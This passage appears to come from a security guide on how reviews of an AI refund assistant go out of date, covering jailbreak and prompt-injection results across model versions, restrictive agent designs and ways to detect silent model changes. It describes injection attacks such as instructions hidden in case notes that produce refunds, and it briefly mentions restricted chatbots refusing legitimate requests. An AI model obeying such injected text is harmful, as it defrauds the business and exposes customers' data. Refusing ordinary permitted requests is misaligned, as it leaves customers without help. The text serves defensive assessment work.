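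Mitra then replayed each generation's attacks on the other three, where only 1.4 to 7.9 per cent worked. Attacks developed on Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4 2.4 per cent of the time. A tester who replayed the old attacks after that upgrade would have measured about a fifth of the success rate of a new search.

Gemma 4 had the lowest overall attack success rate, but 53 per cent of misinformation requests succeeded on it, compared with 17 per cent on Gemma 2. The comparison is rough because Mitra ran the search only three times per model, the models grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters, and a larger judge confirmed only 74 per cent of a sample of replies that the original judge had labelled harmful. However, the overall rate rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 in every run, and also when Mitra sent the harmful requests without any search.

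The general improvement and the individual regressions are therefore compatible. Huang and colleagues looked at a trend over many models, and attack success can fall overall even if it rises from one version to the next. They also used the kind of attacks that developers have had time to study. Greater ability can even make a model easier to attack. Huang and colleagues noticed that small models sometimes looked safer because they couldn't follow a complicated attack and gave useless answers.

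### What a leaderboard can and can't compare

The *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports only one round of tests per model, with four models tested in the last days of June and three newer ones in mid-July. Without repeated tests of the same model, it doesn't show how much a score varies when the version stays the same.

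One comparison of successive model versions counted "universal" jailbreaks, meaning fixed attacks that work on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one field. When an expert designed the attacks, the number of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5. The number stayed about the same or rose in each of the other four fields (chemical weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, explosives and cyberattacks), so a customer concerned only with biological weapons would have missed the lack of improvement elsewhere.

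For Anthropic and OpenAI, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks on either the older or the newer model. The versions may still have differed in resistance, because an attack's success rate could rise from 5 to 50 per cent without the attack counting as universal. The result is also weak evidence about attackers who revise their texts, because Timm and colleagues left such attacks for a later edition.

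### Regressions between the first and latest versions

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, measured whether the code that models write is secure, which is different from whether the models resist attack. Their study is useful here because it compares three successive versions of each of seven model families. They had 32 models, including smaller models from the same families, write 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, then tested whether each program worked and whether it withstood an attack.

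Their main measure is the gap

$$\Delta = P(\text{works}) - P(\text{works and is secure}),$$

which for a single attempt is the share of programs that do their job but fail the attack test. Compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gap was 6.5 percentage points narrower for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 2.7 points narrower for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not statistically significant. Someone who compared only the first and latest versions would see little change and miss that the middle one had done better.

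When models had 50 attempts at each task, the gap for Alibaba's Qwen family widened by 7.4 points in the middle version, which was specialised for code, and then closed again. Comparing only the first and last versions would show little change, but a team that upgraded at each release would have used the worst version until the next one came out.

Individual weaknesses came back too. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing code that runs a user's text as a program, but Gemini 3.1 Pro started again. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek did worse than earlier ones on a task that involves searching text. Earlier models wrote a plain search, while the newer models' code accepted a more flexible kind of search pattern, which makes it vulnerable because an attacker can write a pattern that ties up the computer. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun security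 checks after every change of model.

### Prompt injection can change in the opposite direction

For an assistant that pays refunds, prompt injection matters more than jailbreaks, and an upgrade can affect the two differently. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on harmful requests, but as well or better on prompt injection. The table gives failure or attack success rates in per cent, with the models in order of release:

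| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, no system prompt | 3.1 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Injection benchmark, within 15 attempts | 6.5 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Injection while coding, earlier attacker | 9.7 | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| Injection while coding, stronger attacker | 86.9 | 90.9 | 56.9 |
| The same, with Anthropic's injection detectors | 34.1 | 18.2 | 12.8 |
| Injection while operating a computer | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
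| Injection while browsing | 6.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The security company Gray Swan ran the benchmark in the second row, which includes attacks that try to cause unintended payments. It also built the automated attackers for the coding and computer tests. Both coding attackers trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each, so the high rates apply to an attacker with major advantages. Moving from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 looked like a step back when tested with the earlier attacker, but a clear improvement with the stronger one.

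A test of a new version may also partly test an older one, because the new version can pass some requests to it. If a classifier judges that a request to Fable 5.1 involves dangerous cybersecurity work, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64 per cent of requests. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. The shop's assistant would probably fall back to the older model less often, since fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmark's tool-use runs did.

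Scores from different reports are hard to compare even for the same model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives earlier results from the same Gray Swan benchmark: 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and 2.8 per cent for Fable 5 after 15 attempts. The later figures are more than twice as high, at 4.8 and 6.5 per cent. Anthropic's later results cover nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the tests include the switch to older models. A deployer who compared the old version's score from one report with the new version's score from the next would therefore be comparing results from different tests.

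A model's measured resistance to attack can vary between tests, even within one report. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards, fell between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety but had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Norwegian research institute Simula concluded from the same document, in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in agentic safety, especially against prompt injection.

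Replaying fixed injections can also mislead a deployer about which of two models is safer. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes tests of seven browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections worked on 0.5 per cent of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 2.1 per cent with Sonnet 5. When the attacker could revise each injection over up to 64 attempts, the rates rose to 65.2 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 30.7 per cent for Sonnet 5. For injections meant to change something in an application, which are the closest to an attack that obtains an undeserved refund, the rates were 28.5 and 7.9 per cent. These are rival models, but the ranking of two versions of one model could reverse in the same way.

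If the shop switches to another company's model, the release date is even less useful for predicting attack resistance. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections hidden in material that agents process, attacks succeeded 41.9 per cent of the time on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview and 33.8 per cent on OpenAI's much older GPT-4o-mini. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition, found that resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

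### Findings that an upgrade puts in doubt

Suppose the shop's review found that an instruction hidden in a case note didn't lead to a refund, and that testers couldn't persuade the assistant to give a refund without a photo. Both findings depend on how the old model weighed competing pieces of text, so an upgrade puts them in doubt. The second may be less reliable if the new model is easier to persuade, as Fable 5.1 seems to be. However, no study in this section measured undeserved refunds, and a model that can be persuaded on harmful topics won't necessarily be persuaded to give refunds.

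Findings that an attack succeeded may also no longer hold. The hidden instruction that produced a refund last spring may fail on the new model, but that wouldn't be enough reason for the shop to mark the problem as solved. In Mitra's results, most old attacks failed on a new model generation that new attacks could still break.

The shop's own filters need to be assessed separately from the model. A filter that checks customers' messages before the model receives them will block the same texts whichever model the shop uses. A filter that checks replies is less certain to work as before, because the new model may word a harmful reply in a way the filter has not had to block before. The €100 limit in the shop's code still applies after an upgrade.

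## Why reviews expire faster than for conventional software, and which findings last

A conventional web shop may release new code every day, and people keep finding flaws in its libraries, yet its owner still commissions a penetration test once a year. If reviews of generative AI applications expire faster, those applications must change more often or in different ways.

### Conventional software goes out of date too

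According to *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026), traditional assurance assumes that an assessment of a security control stays valid until the program, its rules, its scope or its environment changes.

That assumption was never quite safe. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports that CVE records, the public entries for known software vulnerabilities, rose from 39,638 in January to October 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. AI tools that find vulnerabilities probably explain part of the rise, though few records name the tool used. Where the age of the code was known, severe flaws at least ten years old were recorded 6 to 11 times as often per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Any reviewer who had passed a program with one of these flaws had been wrong from the start without anyone knowing it.

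Owners may have little time to react. Among vulnerabilities that the US agency CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time from record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026.

The shop's assistant shares these problems. It has a login page, a database and payment code like any web shop, plus a prompt, an index and a model. If the code is the same, a review of the assistant can go out of date in every way that a review of the conventional application can, and in several others. This argument needs no measurements, but it doesn't show how much faster the assistant's review expires. A shop that moves some of its rules into a prompt may also release less code than before.

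### Reading a change and tracing its effects

A programmer can compare two versions of a program line by line and can often work out which parts a change affects. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) explains that strict boundaries between components make isolated changes easy. Machine learning systems mix their inputs together, which leads to the paper's principle that "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper covers prediction models at Google, but a system prompt has the same property because every reply depends on the whole prompt.

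The shop can also compare two versions of a prompt line by line, but the comparison doesn't show what the application will do after the edit.

Developers often document prompt edits poorly. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Developers mentioned the prompt in only 204 of 931 commit messages (the notes attached to a set of changes), and in most of those they wrote little more than "Update prompts". When the researchers tried to check whether documented edits had the intended effect, they could run suitable tests or examples for only 7 of 101 projects. The data end in August 2024, so practice may have improved since.

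Conventional code can also behave unexpectedly. Sculley and colleagues mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of unexpected behaviour from obsolete code. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,464 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The commits that introduced vulnerabilities were typically broader and more complex than the commits that fixed them, so a small fix is poor evidence that the original mistake was easy to see.

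Dangerous commits are also hard to pick out. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested tools that predict which commits introduce vulnerabilities. On Linux commits that had either introduced or fixed a vulnerability, the tools averaged 0.805 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With all the ordinary commits included, the average fell to 0.016, while random guessing would score about 0.006. But Lbath and colleagues found that AI agents can now discover and confirm vulnerabilities in real software without human help. That makes it more practical to check every code change, which may widen the gap between code and prompts.

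### Pinning and its limits

A deployer can pin a software library to an exact version and keep a copy for as long as it likes, but it can use a provider-hosted model snapshot only until the provider retires it. The difference comes from who hosts the component, so a deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the model files too.

Pinning doesn't always make conventional software safer. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) reports a simulation of npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The results are evidence against individual projects pinning their direct dependencies for security, but they support coordinated pinning in critical packages. A project that pins only its direct dependencies may still receive new versions of the packages those depend on.

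A pinned component also keeps its flaws. Przymus and colleagues found that kernel developers fix newer versions sooner, while older ones retain unresolved vulnerabilities. Pinning therefore keeps a finding about a component's behavior valid, but not a finding that it has no known vulnerabilities. Sculley and colleagues note that a frozen copy of data similarly prevents unexpected changes but can become stale. If the shop froze its index after every review, customers would soon get answers based on an old returns policy.

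### Changes made by outsiders

An ordinary web shop contains text written by strangers, such as product reviews and delivery notes. This text changes all day without changing what the program does, provided the programmers have kept it from running as a command. Programmers sometimes get this wrong, and code in a product review may then run in other visitors' browsers, but they know how to prevent it.

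A new complaint can change what the assistant's model does even if the shop releases no update, and the shop can't rule this out. This is the clearest difference in kind between the two applications.

Vendor changes distinguish generative AI from conventional software less clearly, because vendors also update conventional software without customers' approval. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike affected millions of devices. Nguyen and colleagues cite the outage as an example of a small mismatch with severe consequences. Customers often benefit from updates they don't have to approve, however. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which silent updates reached half of the vulnerable computers in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates.

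*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) uses "evidence decay" to describe when a system no longer merits an earlier favourable judgement because its operating context has changed, even if it failed no tests at release. The findings of an annual penetration test of a conventional application can decay in this way too, so the useful comparison is how quickly each kind of review goes out of date.

### A simple model of decay

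Suppose component $i$ changes $\lambda_i$ times a month on average, and each change has probability $q_i$ of overturning at least one finding in the review. If changes arrive at random, those that overturn something arrive at a rate of $\lambda_i q_i$ a month. The chance that none has arrived after $t$ months is $\exp(-t\lambda_i q_i)$. Multiplying these chances for all components gives

$$P(\text{all findings still hold}) = \exp\left(-t \sum_i \lambda_i q_i\right).$$

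The values below are invented for the shop's assistant:

| Component | Changes a month ($\lambda_i$) | Chance of overturning a finding ($q_i$) | $\lambda_i q_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 8 | 0.02 | 0.160 |
| Index | 30 | 0.002 | 0.060 |
| Model | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.099 |
| Sum | | | 0.319 |

For comparison, suppose a conventional application has four releases a month, each with a 0.01 chance of overturning a finding. The chance that the whole review still holds would then be:

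| Application | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 73% | 38% | 2% |
| Assistant with prompt and model frozen | 94% | 84% | 49% |
| Conventional application | 96% | 89% | 62% |

In this example, one model upgrade is 15 times as likely to overturn a finding as one prompt edit, but the prompt still accounts for half of the total because the shop edits it often. Freezing only the model would raise the 12-month figure from 2 to 7 per cent.

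Requiring every finding to still hold is a strict test. If the report has 20 findings that are equally likely to fail, independently of one another, a 2 per cent chance that all of them still hold after a year means that each has about an 83 per cent chance. Sixteen or seventeen would probably still be right, but the shop wouldn't know which.

The formula assumes that changes are independent, but they often aren't. Developers tend to edit prompts when they switch to a new model, and Tafreshipour and colleagues found commit messages about adjusting a prompt for a particular model. The assumption of random timing matters less. If the shop made exactly 24 prompt edits, 90 index updates and one model upgrade in three months, the result would be 36 per cent instead of 38.

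The formula also leaves out repairs and new attacks on an unchanged application. The shop may notice a problem and fix it, or a later edit may happen to undo the harm. Fixes can also fail. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7 per cent of 4,080 security fixes didn't fully remove the vulnerability.

A constant rate per release may be reasonable for code, but only if releases are similar in size. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) reports that a line of code written in 2020 was as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as one written in 2016. This suggests the risk per line is steady, so a large release should count for more than a small one.

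The 2 per cent figure is a poor forecast for a mixed group of applications, even if the average rate is right, because rates differ between shops. Suppose half of all shops have a total rate of 0.1 a month and the other half 0.538. The mean is still 0.319, but about 15 per cent of the reviews would hold in full after a year, nearly all of them at the slower-changing shops.

### What is known about the rates

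The best published figures are for conventional code. Nguyen and colleagues traced known vulnerabilities to 5,101 of 88,178 commits (5.8 per cent) in FFmpeg, a program that processes video, and to 4,614 of 993,704 commits (0.46 per cent) in the Linux kernel. For FFmpeg they used an algorithm that works back from each fix, while for Linux they relied on developers' own notes about which commit a fix corrects. Both counts leave out undiscovered vulnerabilities.

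Even the lower rate could reverse the comparison in the example. If each of the conventional application's four monthly releases contained 20 commits, and each commit had the Linux rate of 0.46 per cent, the total would be about 0.37 a month, compared with the assistant's 0.32. This comparison is unfair in some respects, because a web shop differs from an operating system kernel and a new vulnerability may not contradict anything in a review. The example also leaves out the assistant's own code. But the large gap between 62 and 2 per cent comes from the invented values.

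Tafreshipour and colleagues don't give a monthly rate for prompt changes. They found 1,262 changes in only 243 of the 1,568 projects they selected, an average of about five for each of those 243, over histories of different lengths. Eight edits a month therefore looks high for open-source software. It may be more realistic for a company whose support staff edit a live prompt, but those edits wouldn't appear in a public code repository.

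They also confirmed 15 changes, or 1.2 per cent, that made a prompt contradict itself. One prompt that said chapters shouldn't be short later gained the instruction "Keep it short!" This rate is close to the invented 2 per cent, but it doesn't measure security, because many contradictions have no effect on security and a consistent edit can still make the assistant easier to defraud.

Model releases are easier to count. DeepSeek put ten releases behind one name in nineteen months, or about 0.5 a month, while a customer who pins a dated snapshot might face one upgrade a year. Nobody seems to have published the chance that such an upgrade, or an index update, overturns a finding in a deployed application. Studies of model versions report changes in attack success rates, but calculating $q_i$ from those changes would require listing the original findings and retesting each one.

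A review of the assistant is therefore likely to expire sooner than a review of the same application without the AI components, but nobody yet knows whether it expires twice or ten times as fast.

### Findings that survive a model change

A finding lasts longest when it doesn't depend on the components that change most. A review of the assistant could include all of these:

| Finding | What it depends on | What could overturn it |
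|---|---|---|
| Customers must log in before the assistant looks up an order | Login code | A new route to the lookup tool |
| The lookup returns only the customer's own orders | A database query tied to the login session | Code that lets the model choose the customer |
| No single refund exceeds €100 | A check in the payment code | A change to the check, or a second payment tool that bypasses it |
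| Nobody can reach the index database from the internet | Network settings | A change to the servers or firewall |
| An instruction hidden in a case note didn't produce a refund | Model, prompt and retrieved passages | A change to any of them |
| The assistant asked for a photo when a customer argued | Model and prompt | A change to either |

Periodic reviews suit the first four findings. Only changes to code and infrastructure can affect them, because $q_i$ is zero for the prompt, the index and the model. With the invented values for the conventional application, there is a 62 per cent chance that all four still hold after a year, so an annual test makes as much sense for them as for a conventional web shop. The last two findings can expire the day after the review, and *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) warns operators not to rely on an earlier adversarial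 evaluation after even a minor model upgrade.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend deterministic controls, such as transaction limits and restricted tool permissions, wherever a rule can be enforced outside the model, partly because an auditor can inspect these controls.

The reviewer needs to check that a limit is outside the model. If the model supplies the customer number and the database trusts it, the finding about customers' own orders depends on the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who persuades a support chatbot to return somebody else's order. The developer can prevent this by asking for the user's credentials when the model tries to start a return, or by blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session.

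A limit in code also gives the shop a lasting estimate of the worst case. If the payment software allows at most $N$ refunds a day of at most $C$ each, the daily loss cannot exceed $N \times C$. With 50 refunds and a cap of €100, the maximum is €5,000. A model upgrade can change how much a fraudster obtains, but it cannot change that maximum.

Srivastava (2026) describes an invented refund agent of this kind in *R-BED*. Hostile notes make the agent request a refund above the limit in 3 of 20 tests. After the developers add a check on the server, the attacks still produce requests, but none of 60 forced attempts results in a payment. The numbers are all made up, so they illustrate the method but don't show that it works.

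Srivastava's method lists, for each piece of evidence, the components it depends on and how strongly it depends on them. A change then affects only the evidence that depends on the changed component. In the example, a major model change leaves one piece of evidence unaffected but invalidates the evidence that the server rejects refunds above the limit. This is surprising because that rule is supposed to hold whatever the model writes.

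A finding that a payment limit holds can outlast a change of model if the reviewer has read the code and confirmed that every payment passes through the check. The finding may be short-lived if the only evidence is 60 failed attempts to exceed the limit, because a new model might write a request in a form that nobody tried, such as an amount in another currency, and the check might mishandle it.

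The method may be too lenient about prompts. In the example, a very small prompt edit affects no evidence, and Srivastava acknowledges that the rules don't account for such edits adding up. A team that made eight of them a month could end up with a very different prompt without triggering a review.

However, checking everything after every edit would be impractical. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) quotes a practitioner's caution against reassessment after each minor change, and recommends reassessment only when a change could materially affect the claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the leading AI developers, proposes matching assessment frequency to the speed of change. Governance and incident response would get periodic in-depth reviews, while automated systems would continuously monitor API behaviour and configuration. The shop could divide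 its findings in a similar way.

### Designs that restrict the model

The shop can make more of its review last by leaving fewer decisions to the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that do this, all based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once a model has read it. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each design gives up some flexibility.

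The simplest design is the action selector. The model matches each request to an action on a fixed list, such as sending a link to the customer's latest order, and never receives the action's result. An attacker can at most make it choose the wrong action. If every action is safe, that limit still holds after any model upgrade.

In plan-then-execute, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any outside material. A hostile case note can't add a refund to a plan that contains only an order lookup, but it may still alter the details of a planned step, such as the text of an email. The design also doesn't protect against instructions in the user's own message, which is a serious gap when the customer is the likely fraudster. In a more elaborate version, code-then-execute, the model writes a short program instead of a plan.

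Two other designs separate reading untrusted text from using tools. In the dual LLM design, one model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes its results as named placeholders to a second model, which has tools but never reads the text and can use the placeholders without seeing their contents. The map-reduce design processes each document separately and allows only a restricted answer, such as yes or no, so a hostile supplier's manual can corrupt only the answer about that manual.

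Context minimisation removes text from the model's context once it is no longer needed. For example, the model turns a customer's message into a database query, and the software deletes the message before the model writes its reply. Instructions in the message therefore can't influence how the model presents the result.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation for a furniture shop's support chatbot. The main drawback is that the chatbot will refuse legitimate requests that its developers didn't anticipate. They also consider injection through retrieved documents unlikely because they assume that outsiders wrote none of the text, but the shop's case notes include text that outsiders wrote.

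Isolation can also prevent an assistant from doing its job. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) criticises an earlier design, f-secure LLM, for keeping untrusted data out of the agent's planning even when the user wants a decision based on that data. A refund assistant has to make such decisions because the complaint is the reason for the refund. The paper also reports that in another design, IsolateGPT, the untrusted part could compromise the trusted part by returning malicious results. The paper proposes a competing system, so its criticisms may be biased, but the IsolateGPT example shows why a reviewer should test the separation before relying on it.

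Such restrictions have less evidence behind them than their popularity suggests. Lbath and colleagues found no measured outcome for least privilege, the practice of giving each user or program only the access it needs. They rated the evidence for compartmentalisation as moderate, using the example of Site Isolation, which separates websites from one another inside the Chrome browser. It covered 94 bugs reported from 2014 to 2018 that let one site bypass the barriers protecting another, and reports of such bugs fell from nine to two in six months. These results come from conventional software, and none of the studies tested the defences against AI-based attackers. The lack of statistics matters less for the refund cap, because a reviewer can read the code and see what it allows.

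The shop might choose a compromise based on the dual LLM design, in which a model without tools reads the complaint and fills in a form with the order number, the type of fault and whether there is a photo. Code would then pay the refund if the order record showed delivery, the form was complete and the amount was within the cap. A hidden instruction could change only the entries on the form. A fraudster could still lie about the kettle, as he could to a human employee, and the model might misread a photo.

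Customers whose problems didn't fit the form would have to wait for an employee, so the shop would save less time than it hoped. It would also rely again on human approval, which is a less predictable safeguard. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, so the €100 cap should also apply to refunds that employees approve in the assistant's queue.

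## How to detect that a model or another component has changed

By comparing files, the shop can tell for certain whether its own prompt, tool definitions or index have changed since a review. With the provider's model, it sees only the replies, which vary between requests even when nothing has changed, so it has to judge from samples.

### A record of the shop's own configuration

Findings about conventional software usually come with an identifier for the exact software they describe. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives the example of a firmware audit that cites a hash of the file, so that anyone can later check whether a device runs the same firmware. The shop can likewise record a hash of everything it controls, including the system prompt that the reviewer tested.

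The shop should hash the prompt text its software sends, not the file that employees edit. A hash of the file could have missed the old instructions that got into Grok's prompt in July 2025. If the prompt includes today's date, the hash will change every day, so the software should hash a copy with such fields left blank and log their values separately.

For the index, the shop needs a manifest with one line for each chunk. Comparing hashes of the whole manifest shows whether anything changed overnight, and comparing the two manifests line by line shows which lines changed. The program should build the manifest from the index itself, because a failed deletion can leave old chunks there.

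A minimal record for the support assistant might look like this:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Hash of the text as sent, plus the values of variable fields |
| Tool definitions | Hash of all names, descriptions and inputs, including those from outside servers |
| Index | For each chunk: document, version, hash of the text, time added |
| Permissions | For each chunk: who may read it, according to the index and according to the file system |
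| Retrieval | Embedding model, chunking method, number of passages, reranker |
| Model | Name requested, name returned, provider, region, date and time |
| Filters and settings | Version and thresholds of each filter, randomness, reasoning level |
| Code | Identifier of the exact version, including the €100 check |

The shop should store copies of the prompt and index too, since a hash can reveal a change but can't undo it.

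The entry for the model is the least reliable. According to OpenAI's *gpt 5.6* guide, the alias gpt-5.6 routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol, so a log that recorded only the alias would not show if the alias were later pointed to another model.

OpenAI used to offer a field called system_fingerprint, which identifies the backend configuration behind each reply and is more precise than a model name. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values from six model names in spring 2026, always with the same prompt and settings. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different values, and the most common value never accounted for more than 18.8 per cent of replies. The values varied for dated snapshots too. A tester who treated every new value as a new model would have constantly reported model changes. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API doesn't include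 it.

The number of input tokens on the bill can be more useful. If the shop sends the same text every day and the count suddenly rises by 25, the provider may have added its own instructions or changed how it splits text into tokens. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared such counts with the official format for 75 endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, and found that 44 per cent deviated. The count would stay the same if the provider rewrote a hidden prompt without changing its length.

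### Service integrity

Zhou and colleagues define what a customer should be able to expect from the provider's side. Let $M^*$ be the model the customer contracted for and $S$ the system that actually answers. Service integrity requires that, for every input $x$ in the customer's workload,

$$D\big(S(x), M^*(x)\big) \le \epsilon,$$

where $S(x)$ and $M^*(x)$ are the probability distributions of complete replies and $D$ is an agreed measure of distance between them. (A second condition says that the bill must match the tokens used.) The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for harmless numerical differences between chips or batches of requests. If it were zero, a busy afternoon could put an honest provider in breach.

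A customer can't measure this distance directly for a closed model, because only the provider has the weights of $M^*$. The shop can only compare today's replies with earlier ones. If it collected the earlier replies while the provider had a bug, as Anthropic did in August 2025, the repair would show up as a change.

A check for changes should also compare each day's replies with those from the time of the review, not with the previous day's, because ninety daily changes that each stay within $\epsilon$ could add up to a distance of $90\epsilon$.

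Checking whether two replies are identical doesn't work as a test for a changed model, even with randomness turned off. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 questions to several hosts of two open models and ran the same models themselves, always choosing the most probable token. The hosts' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own runs.

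The shop therefore needs a statistical test. Suppose the assistant asked for a photo in 45 of 50 trials during the review and in 41 of 50 today. If the true rate was 86 per cent on both days, the two counts would still differ by four or more about 30 per cent of the time. A statistical test caps the rate of false alarms, and its power is the chance that it detects a real change.

### Comparing samples of text

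*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two collections of replies to the same prompts, one from a trusted reference and one from the API being tested. The reference can be a copy of an open model or the same API at an earlier date. The tests typically used 25 prompts with about ten replies each, cut off at 50 tokens.

Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a single prompt it is

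$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')],$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions of replies and $k(y,y')$ counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose two old replies agree in 12 positions on average, two new ones also in 12, but an old and a new one in only 9. The MMD, before scaling, is $12 + 12 - 2 \times 9 = 6$. For an unchanged model it would be close to zero.

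The tester uses a permutation test to find out whether 6 is large. This means mixing all the replies, splitting them at random into two groups and recalculating the value, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5 per cent of these shuffles give a value as large as the original, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than $1, and 11 endpoints failed. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

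The test is much worse at detecting small changes, such as running the model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. It compares replies position by position, so if the model began starting its replies with "Sure", every later word could shift and the change could look large. It also can't detect a change that appears only after the fiftieth token or only with prompts the tester didn't send.

### Tracking log-probabilities

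Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token along with the text. These carry much more information than the chosen token alone. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 70 to 65 per cent, a tester who sees only the text needs hundreds of replies to notice.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in return. They repeat this, average the log-probability of each candidate token, and compare the averages from two periods:

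$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ and $n$ is the number of different tokens seen. A permutation test then shows whether $S$ is larger than chance would explain. The averaging is necessary because the log-probabilities themselves fluctuate between identical requests.

A single letter works because most changes to a model affect all its weights. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models, by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise, and tried three methods on them. The score below is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 would be guessing. The costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices:

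| Method | Score | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD on text | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking detected changes as small as one fine-tuning step (one adjustment of the weights, based on one example) at about a thousandth of the cost of comparing text. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. In one model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as a regular fine-tuning step.

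Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour, some of them for months, and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about the earlier changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter said it makes changes regularly.

None of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected was at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They found no change in the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, yet Ristea and Mavroudis recorded 129 fingerprint values for it the following spring. The periods differ, and Chauvin and colleagues ignored small shifts, but the results suggest that most new fingerprints came with little change in the output.

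A test that checks only one token of output can miss some changes. For example, a provider could make the model stop sooner at busy times without affecting how replies begin. A provider could also recognise the unusual requests and treat them differently or refuse them. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

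### Which APIs return log-probabilities

In 2025 only 23 per cent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. Support varies by model as well as by company, and some of this information is more than a year old:

| Provider | Log-probabilities | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 series | Up to 20 per token | 2025 |
| OpenAI, gpt-5.4 | 20, with reasoning turned off | 2026 |
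| OpenAI, gpt-5.4-mini | Request failed | 2026 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI-compatible interface | None | 2026 |
| xAI | 8, on all models offered through OpenRouter | 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 20 | March 2025 |
| Google Vertex AI | 5 | March 2025 |
| AWS Bedrock, Mistral | None | March 2025 |

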